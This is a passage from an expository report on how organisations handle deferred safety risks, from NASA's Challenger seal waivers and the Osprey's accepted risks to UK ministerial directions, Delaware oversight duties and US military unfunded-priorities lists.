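The records described so far leave things out. By contrast, NASA's record of the seals in the Space Shuttle's booster rockets was mostly accurate about the danger, but NASA flew the shuttle anyway.

Morton Thiokol made each booster in segments that technicians joined before launch. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the hot gas inside, and the secondary ring was a backup for the primary. In a 1977 test, engineers found that pressure like that at ignition bent the metal parts of the joint slightly apart, which widened the gap the rings had to fill.

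NASA rated every important part by what would happen if it failed. In 1980 it gave the joint a rating of 1R, meaning that its failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew but that it had a backup. In December 1982 NASA removed the R, because further tests suggested that the secondary ring might not seal once the joint had opened. Programme rules required a backup for a part this important, so the shuttle could not fly without a waiver. An official at NASA headquarters approved one in March 1983, and it covered the flights that followed.

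The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry that reported in 1986, found that many Thiokol and NASA documents still described the joint as having a backup after the rating was corrected. A problem-tracking system at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, still listed the old rating more than five weeks after the accident.

Meanwhile, gas was eroding the rings in flight. It had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches on the second shuttle mission in 1981. After more erosion in February 1984, engineers calculated that it could reach at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test suggested that a ring would still seal after losing 0.095 inches. With this margin of 0.005 inches, they concluded that erosion was no reason to stop launches.

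In April 1985 a primary ring in a different joint, at a booster's nozzle, eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed. The secondary ring also eroded, but it held. In response Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, imposed a *launch constraint*, which bars further flights until someone resolves the problem or formally waives the constraint. He then waived it for six flights in a row. The commission found that the senior shuttle managers who approved Challenger's launch knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers.

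Five days before that launch, the tracking system at Marshall recorded the seal problem as closed. Mulloy told the commission that staff had entered the closure by mistake after Thiokol asked for it. On 28 January 1986, a very cold morning, a joint in the right-hand booster failed and the seven people aboard Challenger died.

### Normalised deviance and its critics

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA managers had followed the rules when they used waivers, which were the official procedure for a part that didn't meet a requirement. She had initially suspected that managers broke safety rules under pressure to keep to the schedule, and the waivers had looked like evidence of it.

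Vaughan called what happened the *normalisation of deviance*. A group examines a departure from what it expected and decides that the risk is acceptable. The departure then becomes part of what the group expects, so the next one has to be larger to cause alarm. The original expectation was that the rings would not erode at all. In her account, the booster engineers repeatedly went through the same sequence: a sign of danger, a formal acknowledgement that the risk had risen, a review of the evidence, a formal acceptance, and another launch. The paperwork from each acceptance made the next easier to justify.

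The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, attacked managers' argument that an O-ring eroded by a third of its radius still had a safety factor of three. In an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that the rings were not designed to erode, so erosion showed that something was wrong and could not be evidence of a safety margin. He compared taking comfort from earlier successful flights to taking comfort from surviving the first shots in Russian roulette.

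Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial accidents, thought that Vaughan's account of the Challenger launch gave too much weight to culture and too little to power. Events the night before the launch support his view. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous flight. After NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and one executive told the head of engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, had warned in a memo six months earlier that the seals could cost lives. The engineers did not regard the weakness as normal, but they were outranked.

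Vaughan's account fits the years of waivers better than it fits that last night, and it is much easier to apply after an accident. Engineers often revise a limit when tests show that the old one was too strict, and most of those revisions end well, so a raised limit alone is not a sign of trouble. A reviewer can, however, check what each acceptance relied on. A newcomer can see how far things have moved if an entry compares the latest damage with the original design expectation, but not if it compares it only with the damage accepted last time.

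### Keeping a record alive

A waiver with no end date can stay in force after everyone who understood it has left. The shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, seventeen years after NASA lost Challenger. Investigators counted 4,222 parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. Waivers covered 3,233 of them, and NASA had left more than 36% of those waivers unreviewed for ten years.

An expiry date helps only if something happens when it arrives. At OPM, 21 of 47 major systems were due for renewal of their security authorisation in 2014. Eleven missed the deadline and kept running, although the inspector general recommended that the agency consider shutting them down. American airlines follow a firmer rule. They may fly an aircraft with certain equipment broken, but they must repair it within a set period, which is three, ten or 120 days for the most common categories. After that,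 the aircraft must stay on the ground unless the airline obtains an extension. This works partly because a spare part is usually available within days. The rule would be harder to apply to a hospital that has a bad roof and can only close the ward beneath it.

Counting deferrals takes much less effort than an expiry rule. If Challenger's paperwork had included the line "constraint waived six times", a senior manager might have asked why. The fixed completion date in the federal plans serves a similar purpose, and the school could add a column for the number of times the head has postponed the roof work.

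There is little direct evidence that any of these devices makes repairs happen sooner, and the best of it concerns deadlines. In 2021 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ordered federal agencies to meet deadlines for fixing flaws that attackers were known to be using. Agencies had to report their progress, but SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* (2026) notes that they faced no penalty for being late. CISA reported in 2023 that organisations fixed listed flaws nine days faster on average than other flaws, and 36 days faster when the flaw was exposed to the internet. Some of that gap would exist without deadlines, because staff hurry to fix flaws that attackers are already using.

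Publishing totals is weaker still. The NHS maintenance backlog has grown in public view for more than a decade. The government has set up a fund for critical safety risks in hospital buildings, and the Department of Health and Social Care's *Estates Safety Fund* (2026) lists its first schemes, with allocations up to 2030. The risk classes probably help officials choose among hospitals, but the NHS Alliance complains that ministers have held overall capital spending flat.

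Frequent re-approval can also overload reviewers. Reviewing 3,233 waivers every year would mean about 13 each working day, and reviewers at that pace would soon sign without reading. In a June 2026 directive that allows for this limit, CISA (2026) tells agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws quickly and defer action on the others. The agency was responding partly to AI, which has affected how many flaws are found and left less time to fix them, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* (2026). A deferred flaw still needs a calendar date for review, or nobody may look at it again.

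## Who may accept the risk that remains

Every deferred repair leaves a risk, and organisations with serious hazards usually have a rule about who may accept it. The more serious the risk, the more senior the person who must sign to accept it. At the invented site, a shift supervisor might sign for a slippery loading bay, the site manager for the roof and the owner's board for the chemical store.

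A senior person has less to gain from keeping one activity on schedule, and can compare its dangers with those of other activities across the organisation. They should also have the power to pay for the fix or stop the work, because someone who can do neither has very little to decide when asked to accept the risk.

### The American military's tiers

MIL-STD-882, the standard whose grid sorts hazards into four risk levels, doesn't specify who may accept the remaining risk. It leaves that to the Pentagon's acquisition rules, according to GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). The relevant rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering.

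| Risk level | Who accepts it | Must the users' representative formally agree? |
|---|---|---|
| High | The top acquisition official of a service such as the Navy, or of the whole department | Yes |
| Serious | A program executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes | Yes |
| Medium or Low | The programme manager | No |

The department has since taken the name Department of War. Its official list, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the instruction in force and unamended in September 2026.

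The requirement to sign before exposing anyone to the hazard dates from 7 March 2007, according to the NDIA slides. Before then, the standard defined residual risk as the risk left after a programme had implemented or exhausted all its mitigations, and test crews could be exposed to a hazard long before that point.

Acceptance can also lapse. The standard, as reproduced in AcqNotes' *Element 7 "Accept risk and document"*, requires officials to accept a risk again if accident reports or experience in service show that it is higher or lower than they thought. But only new information triggers this, so an acceptance that nobody re-examines can stand for the life of the aircraft.

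The users' representative is a command or agency at the same level as the official who signs, rather than the crew. The representative takes part throughout the system's life, but this step in the standard doesn't require anyone to tell the crew about the risk they face.

Tiers also give people a reason to score hazards lower. For a Serious hazard, such as the vehicle hatch that could crush a hand, the programme manager needs a more senior signature and the users' formal agreement. If the manager's engineers rate its probability one level lower, the manager needs neither and can sign alone.

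### Twelve serious risks on one aircraft

The V-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, is a good test of these tiers because its programme office identified and rated many of its dangers. Even so, four crashes since 2022 have killed 20 service members, according to GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025).

NAVAIR, the Navy's aviation command, published a review of the aircraft in December 2025. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the review lists 12 unresolved risks rated 1D, meaning that they could be catastrophic and should occur at least once in a million flight hours. Another 16 are rated 1E, meaning catastrophic but rarer. The military grid classes 1D as Serious and 1E as Medium. Under the 2020 instruction, a programme manager could therefore accept all 16 Medium risks, each of which might destroy an aircraft, without approval from anyone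 more senior.

Officials accept these risks one at a time, even though the crew is exposed to all of them at once. If each of the 12 serious risks occurred once in a million flight hours, one of them would occur about every 83,000 hours. The review found that NAVAIR did not regularly revisit its airworthiness standards to account for accumulated risk. Six of the 12 had already occurred in flight, in 74 events, three of which were catastrophic.

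The review also supports the worry that people stop questioning a risk once someone has signed for it. Some open risks were labelled "accepted" or "controlled", and the review found that risks were "often identified but not actively worked to closure". GAO put the median age of 28 unresolved risks at about nine years. One danger was a clutch that could slip and then re-engage violently. Engineers first saw this in 2010 and rated it Serious, but five Marines died when it happened to their aircraft in 2022, and the programme had no effective protection against the worst outcome until 2023.

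Risk acceptance only partly explains that delay. The programme had redesigned the clutch and changed its training, but its engineers did not fully understand how the part failed. It had also closed 45 risk assessments by the time of GAO's review. Still, Defense One's *New GAO, Navy reports warn of serious V-22 Osprey safety risks* (2025) quotes the Navy's finding that risks already in its database had led to catastrophic outcomes in five of the 12 most serious accidents of the previous four years.

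*Osprey Aircraft*, GAO's testimony to Congress (Moldafsky, 2026), reports that funding was another obstacle, because the offices that would have to pay for safety work had not consistently agreed to do so and funding priorities shifted during long engineering projects. Full fixes for the gearbox will take until 2034. Gears made from purer steel should cut one cause of gearbox failure by 85%, but an assessment seen by The Air Current concluded that this risk would stay at 1D even then. An official could therefore fund the improvement and still have to accept the same level of risk.

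Some risks never reached anyone for sign-off. Osprey units named overstretched maintenance staff and inexperienced aircrew among their top safety concerns. The programme's process excluded these because the Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force control their own staffing and training. As a result, nobody analysed the risks or decided who should respond.

In a joint programme, the lead service accepts risk for all the participating services. The Navy leads the Osprey programme, but the eight people killed in the Osprey crash off Japan in November 2023 belonged to an Air Force unit. The accident investigation found that the programme office had not passed on its earlier findings about gearbox risk, which limited each service's ability to adapt its own training and guidance.

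NAVAIR has since told program executive officers to review all their programmes' risks every year, and the fleet now gets a yearly briefing on open risks and interim measures. These changes directly address the acceptances that nobody had re-examined. GAO's five recommendations, which include deciding who is responsible for resolving known risks, were all still open in July 2026.

### Ministers who overrule their officials

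The Osprey's approvals went up a single chain of officials. The British government has a procedure for a different situation, where a minister wants to go ahead but the official responsible for the money objects.

Each department has an *accounting officer*, usually its most senior civil servant, who answers personally to Parliament for how the department spends public money. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money*, the government's rulebook on spending, sets four standards for a proposal. *Regularity* means it has a legal basis, Parliament's authority and room in the budget. *Propriety* means it meets high standards of public conduct. *Value for money* means it compares well with the alternatives, including doing nothing. *Feasibility* means the department can carry it out accurately and on time.

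An accounting officer who thinks a proposal fails one of these tests raises the problem with the minister. If the minister decides to go ahead anyway, the officer should ask for a formal written direction, according to the government's *Ministerial Directions* page. The officer must then carry out the decision, but the minister becomes accountable for it.

The officer also sends the papers to the head of the National Audit Office, who normally alerts the Committee of Public Accounts, the MPs who examine government spending. Since 2011 the government has normally published directions. If a direction has to stay secret, the officer shares it with the chairs of the Committee of Public Accounts and the committee that shadows the department, as a minister confirmed in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the HM Treasury*. The officer also tells them why it is confidential and when that is likely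 to end.

One direction from February 2015 concerned replacing Pacers, uncomfortable old trains used in the north of England. The accounting officer objected to the cost. The transport secretary replied that such trains were incompatible with the government's plans for growth in the north, and accepted that these wider issues lay outside the officer's remit. Anyone can now read both the objection and the minister's reason for overriding it.

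Officials rarely use the procedure. The Institute for Government (2021), a London think tank, counted 19 directions in 2020, when ministers were spending quickly on the pandemic, compared with an average of fewer than three a year over the previous decade. There were none from 2011 to 2014. During that period the government's project watchdog gave 31 of 191 major projects one of its two worst ratings, and the Institute pointed out that each had the implicit endorsement of its department's top official.

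The small number might mean that the threat of a direction works, since ministers who hear one normally choose another option. It might also mean that officials are reluctant to embarrass a minister. Gus O'Donnell, a former head of the civil service, called the direction the "nuclear option", according to Civil Service World. The count alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but an official who never objects is on record as having approved.

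The procedure is less useful for unfunded safety work because its designers had in mind a minister who wants to spend money. If ministers decline to pay for a hospital roof, the accounting officer may have no new proposal to test. Danger to the public isn't one of the four standards, although an officer could argue that neglecting the roof is poor value for money. A department could borrow the idea by requiring a minister's written instruction, with reasons, before it keeps a building open against its engineers' advice.

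Safety managers could copy another Treasury rule, which requires Treasury approval for any spending, however small, that is novel, contentious or "repercussive", meaning likely to create costs elsewhere in government. In April 2026 the Treasury added guidance to *Managing public money* (2026) on how to interpret those words. A similar rule for safety would send an unprecedented hazard to the top of the organisation even if nobody could score it well enough to place it on a grid.

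### What a company board signs for

A company's board can't approve every risk, so it usually sets a *risk appetite*, a statement of how much risk of each kind it is willing to take to achieve its aims. Managers accept risks within the appetite and bring the rest to the board.

Many such statements are useless for safety because they set the appetite at zero. If the invented site's owner declares that it has no appetite for accidents that could kill its neighbours, the chemical store breaches the policy every day it stays open, and managers soon learn to ignore the policy. A usable statement might require managers to report to the board any potential accident that could kill 100 people and is expected more than once in 10,000 years, and let the site run above that limit for no longer than a year without a new vote. Managers would then have to report the chemical release, which is expected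 once in 2,000 years.

The board also needs to know whether managers are applying the statement honestly. Large companies commonly check this using the *three lines model* of the Institute of Internal Auditors. The first line is the managers who run the activity and own its risks. The second is the risk and compliance specialists, who set methods and challenge the managers' scores. The third is the internal auditors, who check both groups and report to the board independently of management.

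At the hypothetical site, the plant manager rates a release from the store, a central safety team questions the rating, and an auditor later checks whether the team really did. Auditors don't accept risks. Under the institute's standards, a chief auditor who believes managers have accepted too much risk must raise it with senior management and, if that fails, with the board. This escalation resembles the accounting officer's objection, but it isn't made public.

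British banks used the model before the 2008 financial crisis. In 2013 a parliamentary commission on banking standards harshly criticised it, saying that the three lines had encouraged "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Each line can assume that another has caught the problem. The commission also thought that responsibilities had become blurred, and that the staff who were supposed to challenge traders lacked the status to do so. A safety team whose budget and promotions depend on the plant manager would be just as weak.

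### Directors' duty of oversight in Delaware

More than half of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts largely decide what directors must do about risk. Shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the company.

The duty dates from *Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million after an investigation into payments to doctors who referred patients to it, and its shareholders sued the directors for failing to stop the payments. Chancellor William Allen approved a modest settlement. He wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for reporting problems to them, but that only a sustained or systematic failure would make them liable. He called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. In 2006 the Delaware Supreme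 Court confirmed that directors breach the duty if they utterly fail to set up a reporting system, or set one up and consciously ignore it.

For years almost every such claim failed at the start. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made them more credible. Ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people, and the company had to recall all its products. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the complaint alleged that the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it. The company argued that it had followed food safety regulations and passed inspections. The Delaware Supreme Court replied that this did not show any effort by the board to monitor a "mission critical" risk, and let the case proceed.

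Two years later the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aeroplane safety, and the directors treated the first crash mainly as a publicity problem. At that stage the judge, Morgan Zurn, had to assume the allegations were true, and she found that they supported a claim on both grounds. The case settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to governance changes, including more safety expertise on the board.

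Later rulings have extended the duty and shown its limits. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim over the hacking of the software company SolarWinds. Its directors had assigned cybersecurity to committees but heard nothing from them about it for more than two years. The judge thought the reporting poor but saw no bad faith. In a 2023 case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, the court held that senior officers also owe the duty, within their own areas of responsibility.

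In September 2025 the court let a claim proceed against directors and officers of Regions, an Alabama bank. A federal regulator had found that the bank's leaders knew about illegal overdraft fees and kept charging them while looking for other income. Under Delaware law, directors may take bold commercial risks, but they may not knowingly have the company break the law because compliance is expensive.

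The oversight duty is therefore much narrower than a duty to accept only reasonable risks. Suppose the invented site's owner is a Delaware company whose directors receive a full report on the chemical store, discuss the £6 million fix and vote to wait a year. If waiting is lawful, Delaware courts will probably leave that decision alone. Directors who had never asked about the store would be in more legal danger, even if the site's neighbours were no less safe. Under British safety law, by contrast, the test is whether the company did what was reasonably practicable, however carefully the board deliberated.

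Shareholders build these cases largely from minutes and board papers, so a standing agenda item on safety protects the directors whether or not anyone acts on it. The duty therefore gives boards an incentive to document their attention. Delaware strengthened that incentive in 2025 with a law that mostly limits shareholders' inspections to formal records such as minutes and board papers.

### How boards handle safety in practice

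Boards often misread the information they get. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, a panel led by former secretary of state James Baker examined the company's safety management. BP had taken falling rates of personal injury as a sign that its refineries were safe, but the rate of slips and cuts is a poor guide to the chance of an explosion. Much of the safety information the board received measured the wrong risk, and the panel found that the board had not made sure management had an effective system for preventing such accidents.

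Hospitals offer broader evidence, because researchers can compare their results. Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein surveyed the chairs of American non-profit hospital boards for a 2010 article. Fewer than half rated quality of care among their board's top two priorities, and only a minority of boards had any training in it. No chair of a hospital with poor results thought it was worse than the typical hospital. Boards at the better hospitals focused more on quality, but the survey couldn't show whether this improved care or whether well-run hospitals attract attentive boards.

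A new board committee did not end Boeing's safety problems. In 2019, after the second crash, its directors set up a permanent committee on aerospace safety, the kind of body the court later faulted them for lacking. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door came off an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had not refitted the bolts that held it in place. A month later an expert review that Congress had ordered before the accident reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other staff over safety culture. Some employees doubted that they could report a problem without retaliation, which could keep problems from reaching the board committee.

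## How unfunded needs are sent to higher authority

A problem can go unfunded because staff are afraid to report it, or even after it reaches the top of an organisation with a cost estimate. The US military has two formal channels for sending unfunded requests upward. One is for weaknesses in how bases protect themselves against terrorists, and the other takes senior commanders' unmet needs to Congress every year.

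### A weak gate and an emergency fund

Suppose in November inspectors at an American base overseas notice that a truck could break through the main gate and reach a barracks. The guards can park a heavy vehicle across the road at night, but proper barriers would cost $300,000, which the base doesn't have.

Bases must assess three things at least once a year: the terrorists who might attack them, the assets their missions depend on most, and the weak points in their defences. The base's antiterrorism officer then enters the results in a database, which was the Core Vulnerability Assessment Management Program (CVAMP) when the Pentagon's inspector general described the process (DoD OIG, 2017). The commander first does what the base can afford. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the commander reports the vulnerability to higher authority with a request for money.

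One source of money for an unfunded need is the Combating Terrorism Readiness Initiatives Fund, which Congress created in the defence act for fiscal year 1997. The United States Code's *Combatant commands* allows the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, to give money from the fund to a combatant command that asks for it. A combatant command is a headquarters that directs American forces in one region, such as the Pacific, or for one function, such as space.

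The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Combating Terrorism Readiness Initiatives Fund* (2008), which set the rules for applying to the fund, reserved the money for urgent needs. An "emergency" request covered needs that required immediate action to stop or respond to a terrorist act. An "emergent" request, such as one for the gate, typically arose from a change in the threat or from an assessment less than 24 months old. For an emergent request, the base also needed a security plan it had practised, unless the plan was unworkable without the requested item. The fund could not cover ordinary budget shortfalls or pay for permanent posts.

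The base's request went into the same database as the inspectors' finding, and CVAMP linked the two, so a reviewer in Washington could see which weakness the barriers would fix. Every request had to name a weakness it would address. The combatant command ranked the requests from its area, and its lawyers and finance staff checked them. The commander or deputy commander had to approve each one before it went to the Joint Staff, the officers who work for the Chairman.

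Each project needed its own request. If the command had asked for barriers at five bases in one request, the Joint Staff would have had to accept or refuse all five, but with separate requests it could pay for only the two worst cases. Each recommendation for approval had to include an explanation from the relevant service (the Army or Navy, for example) of why that service could not pay. The Chairman or a representative made the final decision. Emergency requests could be submitted at any time, and other requests followed a set schedule.

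| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Commands submit new requests and repeat requests from the previous year |
| 1 October | Joint Staff approves the first round as the new fiscal year begins |
| 3 January | Commands submit further requests |
| 2 February | Joint Staff approves the second round |
| 1 June | Commands should have committed all the money |
| 15 July | Unused money goes to other projects |

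A command that did not commit its money within 90 days could lose it. The deadline suited barriers and alarms, which a base can order quickly, better than buildings. The fund would pay for maintenance only in the year of purchase and the year after, by which time the service should have put the upkeep in its own budget.

### After a refusal

A base that asked the fund for money also had to enter the same need in CVAMP as an *unfunded requirement*, the military's usual term for an unfunded mitigation. It sent that entry to its parent service as a candidate for the service's long-term spending plan, so the need stayed on record there even if the Joint Staff turned down the barriers.

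Suppose the command submits the gate request by 3 January and the Joint Staff refuses it in February. The command may also rank and submit it again in August, for the next fiscal year. If that year ends without funding too, the need no longer counts as emergent, and the service should pay for it from its ordinary budget. By then, nearly two years will have passed since the inspectors noticed the gate.

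The rule has some logic, although the gate is no safer after the second refusal. A need that has waited two years is hardly unexpected, and a fund that kept paying for old needs would soon have no money left for new ones. The rule's weakness is that a command could apply to the fund only after confirming that the service had no money available, so the need goes back to an organisation that has already failed to pay for it. In the meantime, somebody should sign to accept the risk to the soldiers in the barracks.

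Linking each request to a finding makes it harder to ask for more than a base needs. It may also discourage some honest commanders from recording weaknesses, because a commander who records one and gets no money to fix it has created written proof of having known about it.

### What auditors found at the bases

Ranking gets harder as requests move up. GAO's *Actions Needed to Guide Services' Antiterrorism Efforts at Installations* (2002) describes how each base ranked its antiterrorism needs, each major command merged its bases' lists, and each service merged its commands' lists and used the result to decide funding. The commands checked that bases had done their assessments, but they did not always require a written record and did not regularly examine the methods. If one base gives its gate a higher risk score than another base gives a similar gate, the first gate ranks higher in the merged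 list. GAO warned that the consolidated lists might not reflect the most pressing needs.

Fifteen years later, DoD OIG judged the antiterrorism programmes effective at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado and Camp Lejeune in North Carolina. Officers at both bases kept track of which weaknesses they had dealt with. Redactions hide much of what the auditors found elsewhere, but their report recommended that the Pentagon check whether the services were recording their progress in the official database. Less than a month later, the Marine Corps' *Revised Implementation Guidance* (2018) told all Marine commands to document their vulnerabilities in that database.

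The same message gave 1 June 2018 as the approximate date when the Mission Assurance Risk Management System (MARMS) would replace CVAMP. MARMS is more ambitious because it has to combine antiterrorism findings with data on the infrastructure that military missions depend on, and share them across networks with different levels of secrecy. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Mission Assurance Risk Management System* (2020), a budget document from the agency that took over the project, divides the work into seven parts and schedules it to 2025. HigherGov's *Mission Assurance Risk Management System (MARMS)*, a budget page from a company that tracks government spending, shows about $43 million for the system from fiscal 2021 to 2025 and a request for another $9.6 million to continue development in 2026, eight years after the planned switch.

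Recording weaknesses in a database doesn't help much if nobody is responsible for fixing them. From 2020 to 2023 the Navy assessed 14 bases for cyber weaknesses in the systems that control things such as electricity, water and alarms. This programme was separate from antiterrorism, but it also depended on getting funds to repair what it found. DoD OIG's *Audit of Cyber Vulnerabilities Impacting Defense Critical Infrastructure* (2025) reports that the Navy made minimal progress. Its offices could not always agree on who owned a system or who should pay to fix it. Officials described plans for some weaknesses but could not produce an implementation plan or a funding request. They did not know the status of others, and in many cases the people who had known about the assessments had changed jobs without leaving any documents. One official said the Navy thought it only had to identify the weaknesses.

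The Air Force did better. DoW OIG's follow-up, *Audit of Cyber Vulnerabilities Impacting Department of the Air Force* (2026), found that officials had ranked the weaknesses but left some unaddressed because all five bases the auditors visited lacked staff with the right expertise. The bases had to work out for themselves what extra resources they needed and put them in their own budgets, but a base without a cyber specialist may have nobody who can write a good request for one. An emergency fund like the antiterrorism one would not have solved this, because it could not pay for posts.

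### The yearly list for Congress

A base commander's request stays inside the military. The heads of the services and the combatant commands also send Congress *unfunded priorities lists*, which request funding for what the President's budget left out. They don't need the Secretary of Defense's approval to send them.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the services were routinely sending Congress lists of unfunded needs by the mid-1990s, before the law required them. Robert Gates, Secretary of Defense from 2006 to 2011, disliked the lists. According to *Deep Dive*, a critical account by the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, he changed their name from "unfunded requirements" to "unfunded priorities" to stress that the items were not requirements, and urged officers to use the normal budget process. Congress encouraged the lists in its defence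 act for 2013 and made them compulsory in the act for 2017.

The law is section 222a of Title 10 of the US Code. It gives commanders ten days after the President's budget reaches Congress to send their lists. An item qualifies only if the budget does not fund it and a military plan or another validated requirement calls for it. For each item, the commander must provide:

- a summary, including the national strategy objectives it would advance
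- the extra money recommended
- the budget account that the money would go into
- a detailed assessment of each specific risk that the money would reduce
- the requirement that the item addresses
- the reason the President's budget left it out
- any funding for the same requirement in the current and previous years
- the effect on the Pentagon's five-year spending plan

Congress added the last four in its act for 2024. The eight would make a good template for any request to a higher authority. The reason for leaving the item out is especially useful because it shows whether the need arose too late for the budget or the department considered it and put it aside.

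### What the 2025 audit found

GAO's *DOD Should Address All Statutory Elements for Unfunded Priorities* (September 2025) examined all 87 lists that 18 parts of the department sent to Congress for fiscal years 2020 to 2025. The lists contained more than 1,600 items worth $134 billion. Their yearly total rose from $14.7 billion to about $30 billion, an increase of 73% after inflation. Over those years, the lists added only about 3% to the President's budget requests.

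The auditors checked 11 of the 18 organisations' lists for 2025 against the legal requirements, and five of the 11 left out required information. The Army did not describe the effect on the five-year plan for any of its 39 items, or explain why most of them were not in the budget. Indo-Pacific Command's list had the same gaps. Its officials said that the military services own nearly all the projects it lists, so the command often can't see why a service left one out. They also found it hard to produce a meaningful list in ten days. The National Guard Bureau said it had filled in a template from congressional staff that had no space for the effect on the five-year plan or the reason an item was not in the budget.

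The ranking was inconsistent too, partly because of how Congress wrote the law. Commanders must rank their items by urgency, based on how much risk each one reduces. They must rank the whole list, everything except construction, and construction alone, but the law doesn't specify how many lists to send. Five of the 11 organisations sent a single list that mixed construction with everything else, and the Navy sent two separate ones. The Air Force put 26 construction projects into its main list as one entry and itemised them in another, so a reader of the main list could not tell whether the most urgent of the 26 outranked the entry above it. The antiterrorism fund avoided this problem by requiring separate requests.

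The Department of Defense did not merge its lists of unfunded needs either. In its act for 2023, Congress told the Secretary of Defense to put every item from the services, the combatant commands and the National Guard in a single ranking, by how much risk each would reduce. For 2024 and 2025, the Secretary instead sent letters stating that no item on the lists was a higher priority than those in the President's budget.

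That may well have been true, but it didn't show which unfunded item should come first. The managers of the invented site could honestly tell their board that neither of their unfunded fixes, for the fire and the chemical release, was better value than the three they had bought. The board would still need to know which of the two to fund first. Similarly, the letters didn't help Congress choose between an item from the Army and another from Indo-Pacific Command.

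GAO also tried to find out whether the lists led to more funding. It matched listed items to budget lines and found that about half of the matched lines received more than the President had requested. For the Air Force's matched activities from 2020 to 2024, the President requested $30.4 billion and the Air Force listed another $15.3 billion. The Air Force received $36.9 billion. The additional $6.5 billion was about 42% of the amount it had listed.

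This is weak evidence that listing an item gets it funded, because a budget line can cover many activities and Congress adds money for its own reasons. In fiscal 2023, the Air Force listed $858 million for F-35 fighters and received an extra $819 million, but officials said $115 million of the increase was unrelated to the list. The audit also did not compare the matched lines with lines that no commander had listed. Many of those probably rose as well, because Congress was adding money widely in some of these years. Its defence act for 2023 authorised nearly $45 billion more than the President had requested.

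When Congress responds to a list, it may not buy the item that reduces the most risk. In 2020 the Marine Corps listed two F-35B fighters and some spare parts. Marine officials told GAO that Congress paid for four additional aircraft and no spare parts.

### Wish lists or risk lists

Some members of Congress call these documents "wish lists" that weaken budget discipline, while others call them "risk lists" because they show which dangers the budget leaves in place.

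A commander gives up very little by listing an item, whereas adding a ship to the budget means giving up something else. This supports the first view. Indo-Pacific Command listed $3.5 billion of items for 2024 and $11 billion for 2025. GAO learned that most of the increase came from new leaders deciding to list all their needs, when earlier leaders had listed only those they thought most important. The threefold rise therefore didn't mean that the danger had tripled.

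A commander who expects cuts also has a reason to ask for too much. Suppose a command needs $100 million and expects Congress to fund about 40% of any list. If Congress cuts every item equally, the command can get its $100 million by listing $250 million, while a command that lists only what it needs gets about 40% of it. A ranking removes most of this advantage when Congress follows it, because Congress funds the items at the top and leaves out the padding at the bottom. The unclear rules on ranking weaken this check on padding.

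Officers can also leave a popular item out of the budget, list it as an unfunded need expecting Congress to add it, and use the budget for something less popular. One list of unfunded needs included a $1.7 billion destroyer, and some members of Congress asked whether the Navy's official request reflected its most important priorities. The Congressional Research Service doesn't claim that the Navy used the list this way.

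Taxpayers for Common Sense adds that the lists undermine civilian control of the military, because uniformed officers go around the officials who wrote the budget. Lloyd Austin, who was Secretary of Defense in 2023, said he would support dropping the legal requirement. Mike McCord, who ran the Pentagon's finances, wrote that it was "not an effective way to illuminate our top joint priorities". Taxpayers for Common Sense also complains that Congress regularly cuts items in the budget while paying for items on the lists. If the Secretary's letters were right, such swaps leave the country worse protected for the same money.

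The watchdog's claim that commanders do not have to give long-term costs or security reasons for their items no longer matches the law. It is closer to what happens in practice, since GAO found many of the required explanations missing.

The best argument for the lists is that the person who faces a danger often doesn't control the money. A commander in the Pacific depends on projects that the Army, Navy and Air Force pay for, and each service weighs them against its own needs. If Congress saw only the final budget, it would not know that the commander disagreed. Mark Milley, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended the lists in 2021 as a "flexibility option" for lawmakers, who can consult them when they decide to spend more.

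A list therefore needs honest reasons and a real ranking to be a risk list rather than something much closer to a wish list. Judging by the 2025 lists, some commands are producing risk lists and others are producing something closer to wish lists. The Navy gave every required element for its unclassified items except some of the account numbers, while the Army left out most of its reasons. GAO recommended that Congress clarify the ranking rule and that the five organisations supply what was missing. Four agreed, but Special Operations Command did not, arguing that it already asks why each item was left out and that its construction projects are in the five-year plan anyway.

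The watchdog supports a bill that would let officers send lists when they think it absolutely necessary but no longer require them to. This would probably shorten the lists. It would also make sending one a more visible sign of disagreement with the Secretary, so an officer with a real need might not send one.

### What an empty list can mean

For fiscal 2027, the Marine Corps, the Space Force, and the Strategic, Space, Africa, Central and Indo-Pacific commands reported no unfunded requirements, according to Breaking Defense's *No unfunded requirements in FY27, say some services, COCOMs*. The Army, Navy and Air Force together listed about $3 billion, all for construction, and Southern Command listed $230 million. The previous year's lists totalled around $50 billion.

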